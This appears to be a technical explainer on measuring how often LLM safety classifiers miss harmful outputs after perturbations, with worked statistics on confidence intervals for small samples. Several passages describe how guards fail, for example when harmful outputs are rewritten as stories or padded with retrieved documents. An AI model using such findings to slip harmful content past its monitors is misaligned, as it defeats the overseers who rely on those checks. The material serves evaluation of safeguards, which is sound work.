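# Estimating how often LLM safety classifiers miss harmful outputs after a perturbation, with confidence intervals for small samples

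## What a missed detection is and how a perturbation changes the count

A safety classifier is a model that reads a piece of text, or a record of what an AI agent did, and labels it harmful or safe. Other names for it in papers are guard, guardrail, detector and judge. Some developers train a small language model for this job, and others give a general chat model a written rubric to apply. A missed detection is a harmful item that the classifier labels safe.

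Developers usually use a fixed set of human-labelled examples to estimate how often a classifier misses harmful outputs. That estimate may not hold for new material, because a classifier that catches content in one form can miss it after a paraphrase, a translation or a change of style. Labelled sets are also often small. With a hundred harmful examples or fewer, the measured rate can shift by several percentage points depending on which examples happen to be chosen.

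### What a miss costs

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using safety classifiers online, to filter live traffic, and offline, to score safety tests.

In a live filter, a miss lets the harmful exchange go ahead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that sends a biology request to a model with less biological capability than Claude Fable 5 when the classifier fires. If the classifier misses, Fable 5 answers the request. Some filters work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a more accurate classifier. A harmful exchange that the first classifier misses never reaches the second.

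Operators can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company's classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, so the company sets them to trigger on many requests that are probably benign. It calls this a "safety margin". In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. It did not publish a miss rate alongside that figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change led to more missed harm, or how much.

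In a safety test, researchers send harmful requests to a chat model and use a classifier to count the harmful answers. When the classifier misses one, the model looks safer than it is. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, points out that missed harm lowers every attack success rate calculated from the classifier's verdicts. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, add that a model's apparent robustness may come from a response style that the classifier labels safe. Suppose two chat models each give 40 harmful answers to 100 requests, and the classifier misses a tenth of the first model's and half of the second's. Leaving false alarms aside, the test reports 36 harmful answers for the first model and 20 for the second, and a reader concludes that the second is much safer.

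### The confusion matrix and its two error rates

To count misses, researchers need a reference label for each item. Usually several people label it and the majority decides; Eiras and colleagues use a test set with three annotators per item. By convention a harmful item is a "positive". Crossing the reference label with the classifier's verdict gives the confusion matrix:

| | Classifier says harmful | Classifier says safe |
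|---|---|---|
| **Reference label: harmful** | true positive | false negative (a miss) |
| **Reference label: safe** | false positive (a false alarm) | true negative |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful items (the top-row total). Recall, or the true-positive rate, is one minus the FNR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the number of false alarms divided by the number of safe items (the bottom-row total). Each rate uses only one row, so neither depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, but accuracy does. If 10 items in 1,000 are harmful, a classifier that labels every item safe is 99% accurate and has an FNR of 100%.

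An FNR means little without the FPR, because a classifier can get a low FNR by flagging nearly everything. A classifier that ignores its input and flags each item with probability *q* has an FNR of 1 − *q* and an FPR of *q*, so the two add up to 1 for any *q*. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses this sum to evaluate Latent Guard, a published harm detector. When harmful and harmless prompts were disguised in the same way, the detector's FNR and FPR added up to roughly 1 for every language model it ran on.

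When most live traffic is harmless, the share that a filter flags is close to its false positive rate and carries almost no information about misses. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful (an invented figure), the flagged share would differ by only 0.001 percentage points between a system that caught all the harm and one that caught none.

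Faulty reference labels also distort both error rates. In an error analysis of its own classifier, *GLiGuard* (2026) finds that a substantial portion of the apparent misses had debatable "harmful" labels and could reasonably be judged "safe".

### Sorting harmful items by their verdicts before and after

A perturbation is a change to the classifier's input that should leave the correct label as it was. Give the classifier *n* harmful items in their original form, then the same *n* items after the perturbation, and each one falls into one of four groups. The numbers here are invented, for a classifier A and 100 harmful items:

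| | Detected after | Missed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detected before** | *a* = 72 | *b* = 18 | 90 |
| **Missed before** | *c* = 4 | *d* = 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 76 | 24 | *n* = 100 |

The *b* and *c* items are the discordant pairs, on which the two verdicts differ. Five quantities come out of the table:

| Quantity | Formula | Classifier A | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline FNR | (*c* + *d*)/*n* | 10/100 = 10% | How much harm does the classifier miss in its original form? |
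| Perturbed FNR | (*b* + *d*)/*n* | 24/100 = 24% | How much does it miss in the altered form? |
| Change in FNR | (*b* − *c*)/*n* | 14/100 = 14 points | How far does the total of misses rise or fall? |
| Induced miss rate | *b*/(*a* + *b*) | 18/90 = 20% | Of the harm it used to catch, how much does it now lose? |
| Recovery rate | *c*/(*c* + *d*) | 4/10 = 40% | Of the harm it used to miss, how much does it now catch? |

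A short derivation ties them together. The change in FNR is *b*/*n* minus *c*/*n*. Multiply and divide the first term by *a* + *b*, and it becomes (*a* + *b*)/*n* times *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is the share of items detected at baseline times the induced miss rate. The second term becomes (*c* + *d*)/*n* times *c*/(*c* + *d*), the baseline FNR times the recovery rate. So:

**change in FNR = (1 − baseline FNR) × induced miss rate − baseline FNR × recovery rate**

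For classifier A this gives 0.90 × 0.20 − 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.14, as in the table. If the classifier missed nothing at baseline, there are no misses to recover, so the change in FNR equals the induced miss rate.

Rearranging the identity shows that the induced miss rate exceeds the change in FNR by the baseline FNR times the sum of the induced miss rate and the recovery rate. That amount is never negative. On the same data, then, a paper that reports the induced miss rate will print a number at least as large as one that reports the change in FNR, and the worse the classifier was to begin with, the wider the gap can get. Two more invented classifiers, tested on 100 harmful items each, make the point:

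| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Baseline FNR | Perturbed FNR | Change | Induced miss rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 72 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 10% | 24% | +14 | 20% | 40% |
| Classifier B | 20 | 30 | 16 | 34 | 50% | 64% | +14 | 60% | 32% |
| Classifier C | 36 | 14 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 64% | +14 | 28% | 0% |

The detection rate falls by 14 points for all three classifiers. Classifier A still catches four in five of the items it caught before, while classifier B loses three in five but offsets most of that loss by catching 16 items it had missed. Classifiers B and C have the same FNR as each other both before and after the perturbation, so only their item-by-item verdicts distinguish them.

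This matters for reading published results because many papers report an FNR for each condition but no paired counts. From 50 misses before and 64 after, a reader can work out only that *b* is between 14 and 50, so the induced miss rate could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. Classifier A's totals, 10 and 24, narrow the rate to between 16% and 27%. Two separate FNRs therefore constrain the induced miss rate much more tightly when baseline misses are rare than when they are common.

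The choice among the five measures depends on the use. For scoring a safety test, the change in FNR is the better choice because it measures how much the perturbation distorts the count of harmful answers. The induced miss rate is more useful to someone running a live filter, since it shows how much earlier detections depended on the wording.

Safe items can be sorted the same way, with false alarms in place of misses. This is useful because a perturbation that makes a classifier less likely to flag any item, harmful or safe, will raise *b* and lower the FPR. A reader who sees only the results for harmful items will mistake this shift in the threshold for a failure to recognise harm.

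### "Flip rate" has several meanings

Papers on this subject often report a "flip rate", but they define it differently. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, count every changed verdict in either direction and divide by all items. Their measure needs no labels, and they warn that it does not measure accuracy. On harmful items it equals (*b* + *c*)/*n*. Gao counts flips only among the harmful items that the classifier had detected, which gives the induced miss rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studies what breaks when developers replace a model, defines a "negative flip rate" as the number of items that go from right to wrong, divided by all items. On harmful items that is *b*/*n*. For classifier B, these three definitions give 46%, 60% and 30%.

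*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) makes several paraphrases of each original and counts the original as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. Adding paraphrases can raise this rate but cannot lower it. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 3% chance of changing the verdict, about 26% of originals would count as flipped.

Some versions of the flip rate subtract noise, because a classifier may change its verdict when it reads the same input twice. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract the rate of such changes and call the remainder the "excess flip rate". They change the wording of the safety policy and keep the judged content fixed, so their flips don't measure the effect of changing the content. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, subtract the flips that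 follow a trivial change in spacing. Of the classifiers they tested, the one that flipped most under translation also raised fewer false alarms in every language, which is reason enough not to treat flips as misses.

With labels, a flip rate can be converted into a change in FNR. She et al. gave five classifiers 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with harmless retrieved documents attached, as in systems that look up background material before answering. One classifier, Llama Guard 4, flipped on 24% of the queries, and about 90% of those flips went from right to wrong. (She et al. call these "negative" flips, where "negative" refers to the loss of a correct answer, not to the safe label.) Llama Guard 4's FNR must therefore have risen by about 24 × (0.90 − 0.10), or 19 points. Across all five classifiers, the flip rate averaged 10.9% and the share of flips from right to wrong averaged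 72%. Applying the same formula to these averages gives a rise of under 5 points, but the average rise in FNR was 7.3 points. The averages understate the rise because classifiers that flipped more also tended to have a larger share of flips from right to wrong.

### What a sample estimates, and what a confidence interval promises

A researcher who tests 100 harmful items usually wants to use the miss rate in that sample to estimate the rate in a larger population, such as all the harmful answers a certain chat model would give to requests of a certain kind. The estimate varies from sample to sample. If the true induced miss rate is 20% and the classifier detected 90 items before the perturbation, the expected number of new misses is 18, but in about one test out of twenty the count will be below 11 or above 25. A small sample can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. If the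 true rate is 10%, a test on 20 detected items has a 12% chance of showing no new misses.

A 95% confidence interval is a range that a researcher computes from the sample to express this uncertainty. If the researcher drew many new samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that any one computed interval contains the true rate, because the true rate is a fixed number that lies either inside that interval or outside it.

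A method's coverage is the share of its confidence intervals that contain the true value. Some common methods for computing 95% intervals have lower coverage than that when samples are small or rates are close to zero. At 85% coverage, the intervals miss the true value 15% of the time, three times the stated 5%.

The width of a confidence interval depends on the rate's denominator, and the five quantities do not all have the same denominator. Classifier A's induced miss rate is based on 90 items, and its Wilson interval, one standard choice, is 13% to 29%. Its recovery rate is based on only 10 items, so the Wilson interval is 17% to 69%, which is too wide to be very useful. For a test of a given size, a classifier that misses fewer items at baseline has a less precise recovery estimate because there are fewer misses to recover.

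A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the reference labels are correct and, in its simple form, that the items are independent, which ten paraphrases of one answer are not. It also doesn't correct for sampling from the wrong population. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 95% intervals for some of its safety tests. But OpenAI built many of the test prompts around cases that earlier models handled badly, and the card cautions that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". More prompts of the same kind would narrow the intervals without bringing them closer to the rate in ordinary use.

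## Which confidence intervals hold with few labels: two simulation studies

Suppose a classifier misses 1 of 50 harmful outputs. The measured FNR is 2%, but the true rate could be several times higher. The 95% confidence intervals that researchers use most, the Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap, have upper limits of about 6%, while other standard methods extend to about 10.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many small evaluations with known true rates and measured each method's coverage. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, on which the Wald interval relies.) Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for a single rate and warn against the Wald interval and the bootstrap for small samples.

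In all the formulas, *x* is the number of misses among *n* harmful items drawn independently from a population in which the classifier misses a share *p*. The count *x* therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the measured miss rate is *p̂* = *x*/*n*. The interval for a recall of 98% is the mirror image of the interval for an FNR of 2%, so simulation results for accuracy or recall near 100% also apply to miss rates near zero.

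### Five intervals for 1 miss in 50

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations has a roughly normal distribution, so in about 95% of samples the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Nobody knows *p*, so the Wald formula puts the measured rate in its place:

**p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)**

For 1 miss in 50 the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/50), or 1.98 percentage points, and the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. The lower end is negative whenever a sample of 14 or more items contains one, two or three misses. A negative miss rate is impossible, but readers can ignore that part of the interval. A more serious problem is that the upper end is too low. If the true rate were 6%, about 19% of samples of 50 would contain one miss or none, so a single miss is weak evidence against 6%. The problem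 arises because the standard error is calculated from *p̂* instead of *p*. A sample that happens to contain too few misses gives both an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so the interval is narrow when it needs to be wide enough to include the true rate.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids the substitution. It contains every rate *p* for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that same *p*:

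|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two roots are the ends of the interval. With *z* = 1.96 and *z*² ≈ 3.84, they are

**(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)**

For 1 miss in 50, the midpoint is (1 + 1.92)/53.84, or 5.4%, and the interval extends 5.1 points on either side, from 0.4% to 10.5%. The upper end is correct because at a true rate of 10.5% the standard error is 4.3 points, and the measured 2% is 8.5 points lower, or 1.96 standard errors. The midpoint is the miss rate after adding about four imaginary items to the sample, half of them misses. The Agresti-Coull interval, a shortcut some researchers prefer, adds two misses and two detections to the data and then applies the Wald formula. For 1 in 50 it gives −0.6% to 11.7%.

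Both Wald and Wilson approximate the binomial distribution by a normal one. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called "exact", uses binomial probabilities instead. Its upper end is the true miss rate that would give *x* or fewer misses in a sample of *n* only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the true rate that would give *x* or more misses only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the 2.5% point of a Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1) distribution, and the upper end is the 97.5% point of a Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*) distribution. For 1 miss in a sample of 50, the interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% at every true rate and every sample size. Because misses come in whole numbers, no such method can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate, so one that never falls below 95% is usually above it.

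A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates before anyone sees the data. The usual choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *x* misses in *n* items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*), as if the researcher had already seen one miss and one detection. For one miss in 50 items, the middle 95% of Beta(2, 50) runs from 0.5% to 10.4%. Unlike a confidence interval, this "credible interval" has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, but only for someone who accepts the prior. A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the FNR is above 50%, which few people would believe of a working classifier. This assumption hardly affects the interval with 50 labelled items but affects it a great deal with five.

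To compute a percentile bootstrap interval, a researcher draws *n* items with replacement from the *n* labelled ones, calculates the miss rate in that resample, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. For a single rate, simulation is unnecessary because the number of misses in a resample follows a binomial distribution with rate *p̂*. With 1 miss in 50, about 36% of resamples contain no misses, 37% contain one, 19% two, 6% three and 2% more than three, so the interval runs from 0% to 6%. In effect, the bootstrap treats the estimated 2% as the true rate, the same substitution that makes the Wald interval unreliable.

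| Method | 1 miss in 50 | 0 misses in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.05% to 10.6% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.5% to 10.4% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

### What a sample with no misses can show

When the classifier catches all 50 items, the Wald standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The bootstrap interval does too, however many resamples are drawn, because every resample of a sample with no misses consists of 50 detections.

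Samples with no misses are common when the classifier is good. At a true FNR of 2%, a sample of 50 contains no misses 36% of the time. In each of those samples, the Wald and bootstrap intervals have zero width at an FNR of zero and exclude the true rate, so their coverage at that rate and sample size cannot exceed 64%.

With no misses, the upper end of the Wilson interval is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%, for 50 items. A simpler bound comes from the chance of seeing no misses, (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 50 items that is 6%, and the exact solution is 5.8%. The rule of three is lower than Wilson's 7.1% because it is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% error on the upper end, while a two-sided interval splits it between both ends. Either is legitimate if the researcher chose it beforehand and says which it is. The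 uniform-prior interval cuts 2.5% from each tail, so its lower end for 50 items is 0.05%, and it excludes an FNR of zero even though the sample had no misses. A researcher who wants only an upper limit can cut the whole 5% from the upper tail instead.

The one-sided bound also gives the smallest sample that can support a claim. With no misses, 59 harmful items are enough to say that the FNR is below 5%, and 299 are enough for 1%. But even a good classifier will often miss at least one item. If the true FNR is 2%, a sample of 59 contains no misses only about 30% of the time. Allowing one miss raises the requirement for the 5% limit to 93 items.

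### Simulations with true rates spread evenly

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all, and computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Each bootstrap interval used 10,000 resamples, so a shortage of resamples cannot explain the bootstrap's results. They repeated the experiment five times with new random numbers, and the coverage figures barely changed.

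In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% Wald intervals computed from 100 items missed the true rate 7.5% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. At smaller sizes the shortfall in coverage was larger, and the bootstrap also fell well short. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two and regard Clopper-Pearson as wider than necessary. The Wald and bootstrap intervals were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved, so raising their nominal confidence level would be a poor way to correct the shortfall.

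The main experiment's design favours the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. When true rates are drawn from the prior, 95% credible intervals contain them exactly 95% of the time on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew true rates from other distributions, some concentrated near high or low performance, and ran tests at fixed rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. In these tests the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but less so as the samples grew. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so the match between prior and true rates does not explain its good result in the main experiment.

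The 92.5% is an average over rates spread uniformly from 0 to 100%, most of which are much higher than a good classifier's FNR. Only a fifth of them are within ten points of 0 or 100%. With 100 harmful items, the Wald interval's exact coverage, calculated from binomial probabilities, is 93% at a true FNR of 10%, 88% at 5% and 87% at 2%.

### Simulations with many rates near zero

Arawjo chose true rates that lean towards the extremes: 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 92%, 95% and 98%. Seven of the twelve lie within ten points of 0 or 100%. For each combination of rate and sample size Arawjo generated 2,000 datasets. The coverage of 95% intervals, averaged over the twelve rates, was:

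| Harmful items | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |

At 15 items, then, nearly a third of the bootstrap intervals miss the true rate. The averages still hide where the failures happen. Exact binomial calculations for 15 items reproduce Arawjo's figures for Wald and Wilson to the first decimal, and they also separate the rates:

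| True FNR | Samples of 15 with no misses | Wald coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 26% | 96% |
| 5% | 46% | 54% | 96% |
| 10% | 21% | 79% | 94% |
| 20% | 4% | 81% | 98% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 95% | 91% |
| 50% | 0.003% | 88% | 96% |

At 2% and 5%, almost every Wald failure comes from a sample with no misses. The bootstrap fails on the same samples, which is why its average is so close to Wald's. At 30%, where such samples are rare, the Wald interval happens to do better than Wilson. Using the Wald interval therefore does little harm when a study measures an FNR of about a third on 15 items, but the interval is nearly useless when the measured FNR is near zero.

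Wilson's intervals are wider, by about 14% on average, but they still do better when width and coverage are scored together. Arawjo does this with the interval score, which adds to an interval's width a penalty of 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower scores are better. Wilson averaged 0.244 and the bootstrap 0.436. The difference came mostly from the penalty. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap did not help with binary data. With 15 items, a version that corrects for bias and skewness covered the true value 68% of the time, and one that rescales each resample by its own standard error covered it 60% of the time.

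The Bayesian methods did well on average, but one Bayesian interval in Arawjo's table fell to 81% coverage in its worst combination of true rate and sample size. A uniform prior gives almost exactly this coverage at a true rate of 2% with 10 items. One miss in 10 produces an interval that starts at 2.3%, so the interval contains the true rate only when the sample has no misses. The Jeffreys interval, which uses a Beta(½, ½) prior, had the best average score of all, 0.239, and a worst-case coverage of 89%, compared with 91% for Wilson. Arawjo recommends Wilson over Jeffreys to keep to a single statistical framework, and the difference in performance is too small to be a reason against that choice.

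Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks and treated the full benchmark result as the truth. There the bootstrap covered 85.5% at 15 items and 95.3% at 100, much better than with the simulated rates, probably because the benchmark scores were less extreme. Wilson intervals were also wider on average than in the simulation (0.246 against 0.209), which is consistent with more of the rates being near 50%. A bootstrap that works on a typical benchmark may therefore still do poorly for a classifier that misses 2% of harmful items.

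Other simulations agree once the rates are taken into account. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied text classifiers with a true recall between 50% and 95%, or an FNR between 5% and 50%. With high recall and fewer than 50 positive items, Wald coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less, and adding a few items could make it sharply worse. Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all had much better coverage. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports an extreme case from tests of AI agents, where most tasks either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. With three runs per task setup, Wald intervals covered the true success rate 25% of the time and Wilson intervals about 95%. In medical imaging, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026)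 found better coverage for Wilson than for three bootstrap methods at all nine sample sizes tested, though the difference for accuracy intervals was small from 50 items on. That threshold should not be applied to rare misses, because the coverage of Arawjo's bootstrap was still several points too low at 100 items.

### The case for Wald and the bootstrap in large tests

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem for language model evaluations, with good reason. The same formula works for right-or-wrong answers and fractional scores. Tables can show the standard error in brackets below each result, and readers can use it to compute an interval or compare two models. The approach extends to questions that come in related groups and to comparisons of models that answer the same questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary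 unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

Miller gives advice for tests with many questions and suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. This figure comes from calculating how many questions are needed to detect a three-point difference between two models, not from the coverage of intervals. At that size, the choice of interval method often makes no practical difference. For 100 misses in 1,000 harmful items, the Wald interval is 8.1% to 11.9% and the Wilson interval is 8.3% to 12.0%.

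But the approximation can be poor even with many items. For 5 misses in 1,000, the Wald interval is 0.1% to 0.9% and the Wilson interval is 0.2% to 1.2%. At a true FNR of 0.5%, Wald coverage with 1,000 items is about 87%, almost the same as at a true FNR of 5% with 100 items. The expected number of misses is five in both cases, and it predicts poor Wald coverage far better than the number of items does. Safety classifiers with low miss rates can therefore need several thousand harmful items before the Wald interval is reliable.

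Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works when its assumptions hold, but point out that a researcher can rarely tell in advance how many items are enough. The alternatives do no worse in large samples and are as easy to use. For example, SciPy, a standard Python library, computes a Wilson interval in one line. For a single miss rate, these points seem decisive against the Wald interval, because its remaining advantage is familiarity.

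Guardrail studies sometimes use the bootstrap for confidence intervals. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, used 10,000 resamples of 1,445 test prompts, on the grounds that the method needs no assumptions about the distribution and stays robust for accuracies near 0 or 1. The first reason matters little for a right-or-wrong outcome, since the count is already binomial if the items are independent. The second is mistaken for small samples. Several of the study's prompt categories contain only ten items, and for a perfect score on ten items, the bootstrap interval would be exactly 100% at both ends, while the Wilson interval would be 72% to 100%. The study's headline result was barely affected, because for an accuracy of 85.3%, the bootstrap gave 83.4% to 87.1% and the Wilson formula gives 83.4% to 87.0%.

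### When guaranteed coverage is worth the width

In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals, but their coverage never fell below 95% for any combination of rate and sample size. This guarantee matters most at rates below 2%, the lowest rate Arawjo simulated. Suppose the true FNR is 0.35% and the sample contains 50 items. In 84% of samples there are no misses, and the Wilson interval contains the true rate. The remaining samples have at least one miss, and a single miss is enough to raise the interval's lower end to 0.354%, just above the true rate. The nominal 95% Wilson interval therefore contains the true rate in only 84% of samples.

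The Wilson interval errs on the cautious side by overstating the miss rate, while the Wald interval and the bootstrap fail at low rates mostly by understating it. Wilson is therefore good enough for an ordinary research report. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice when other people will act on the bound, such as when a developer has promised not to release a classifier unless its FNR is shown to be under some limit, or when an outside auditor must defend the figure. The extra width of Clopper-Pearson is smallest when misses are rare. For 1 miss in 50, the upper ends are 10.5% for Wilson and 10.6% for Clopper-Pearson. For 25 misses in 50, the Wilson interval is 27 points wide and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 29.

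### What the bootstrap is still good for

The formulas above apply only to a simple share of independent items. They cannot be used for F1, a common summary score that is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). The bootstrap can, because a researcher can compute any measure on each resample, but its intervals still miss the true value too often in small samples. When Anglin simulated F1 for test sets of 30 to 100 items, 10% of them positive, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage.

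Anglin corrects this by adding one imaginary item to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before resampling. In the simulations, this brought coverage for F1 to about 95% in nearly every condition. For a single rate, the equivalent is to add one miss and one detection. A sample with 1 miss in 50 then gives an interval from 0% to 9.6%. A sample with 0 misses in 50 gives 0% to 5.8%, because resampling can draw the imaginary miss. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the ordinary bootstrap under-covers for F1. They prefer a Bayesian calculation that makes much the same correction by starting with one imaginary item in each cell.

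The bootstrap can fail for ratios, because a resample can put a zero in the denominator. When Bowyer and colleagues compared two models by the ratio of their odds of success, some bootstrap intervals were around 10¹⁴ wide. A ratio of two small miss rates would have the same problem.

The bootstrap also works well when items are not independent, if the researcher resamples whole groups, such as an output and all its paraphrases. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, resampling only repeated runs gave 17% coverage for the overall score, while resampling every level of the test's structure gave 95%.

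### How many harmful items to label

Only harmful items count towards the FNR, so if one output in ten is harmful, getting a sample of 100 harmful items takes about 1,000 labels. A researcher who wants a separate rate for each language or style needs a full sample for each.

The number of items needed for a given precision rises with the miss rate, up to a rate of 50%. To estimate a recall of 95% to within five points either way, at 95% confidence, Anglin calculates that a researcher needs 93 positive items with the Agresti-Coull interval. For a recall of 90% the number is 145, and for 80% it is 245. Since a perturbation often raises the FNR, a sample size based on the rate before the perturbation will tend to be too small. It is safer to plan for the highest rate that seems plausible afterwards.

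The table below gives the full width of the 95% Wilson interval in percentage points. Halving the width takes about four times as many items, or twice as many if there are no misses. These widths apply to a single miss rate. A confidence interval for the change between two miss rates measured on the same items needs a paired method.

| Harmful items | 0% missed | 5% missed | 10% missed | 20% missed | 50% missed |
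|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 33.5 | 40.1 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 15.1 | 19.1 | 24.3 | 29.6 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

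## Fifty harmful outputs rewritten in new styles

A classifier's verdict should not depend on whether a harmful output reads as a list, a news item or a story. Eiras and colleagues tested this by rewriting the same outputs in all three styles and recounting the misses. For one classifier, the storytelling style raised the misses from 6 of 50 to 18 of 50. The paper gives no confidence intervals or item-by-item verdicts, so readers have to work out how much of each rise could be sampling error. All counts, p-values and intervals below for this study are calculated from its published rates.

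### Four classifiers and three styles

The outputs came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that includes 300 human-labelled model outputs, 110 harmful and 190 safe. Eiras and colleagues drew 50 of each at random. They then instructed a language model to rewrite each output three times, as bullet points, in a formal news tone and as a narrative, while keeping the meaning.

Human annotation of the rewritten outputs, done without access to the original labels, agreed with those labels at a rate of 1.00 for bullet points, 0.99 for news and 1.00 for storytelling. This step matters because a rewrite that drops the harmful detail turns a correct "safe" verdict into an apparent miss. Here all 50 harmful outputs were still harmful as stories, so lost content does not explain the extra misses in this sample. (The Wilson interval for 0 in 50 still allows up to 7% of such rewrites to lose their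 harmfulness in general.)

The four classifiers, all from 2024, are the one released with the HarmBench benchmark, Google's ShieldGemma 9B, WildGuard, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B. With 50 harmful outputs, every FNR is a multiple of 0.02, so the published rates give the exact number of outputs each classifier missed.

| Misses among 50 harmful outputs (recomputed) | Original | Bullet points | News | Storytelling |
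|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The paper's text says WildGuard's FNR rises by 0.12 under storytelling, but its table shows the FNR going from 0.02 to 0.12, a rise of 0.10. The published accuracy of 0.91 supports the table, because six misses and three false alarms make nine errors in 100 outputs. A rise of 0.12 would mean seven misses and an accuracy of 0.90. The text probably gives the new rate instead of the rise.

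Storytelling is the only style in which more than one classifier missed at least two more harmful outputs than at baseline. The three classifiers that missed more stories also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so part of the effect may be that they flag narrative text less often, whether or not it is harmful. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that some of the classifiers may have seen these outputs, or very similar ones, in training. If so, the baseline understates how often they miss unfamiliar text, and the rise combines the effect of style with the effect of unfamiliarity. In a separate experiment with deliberate attempts to mislead the classifiers, each of the four had a higher FNR under at least one attempt, and the highest FNR was 100%.

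### Why a deterministic classifier still needs error bars

Eiras and colleagues omitted error bars because they ran every classifier at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. A second run on the same 50 outputs should therefore return the same verdicts, unless small numerical differences between machines change them.

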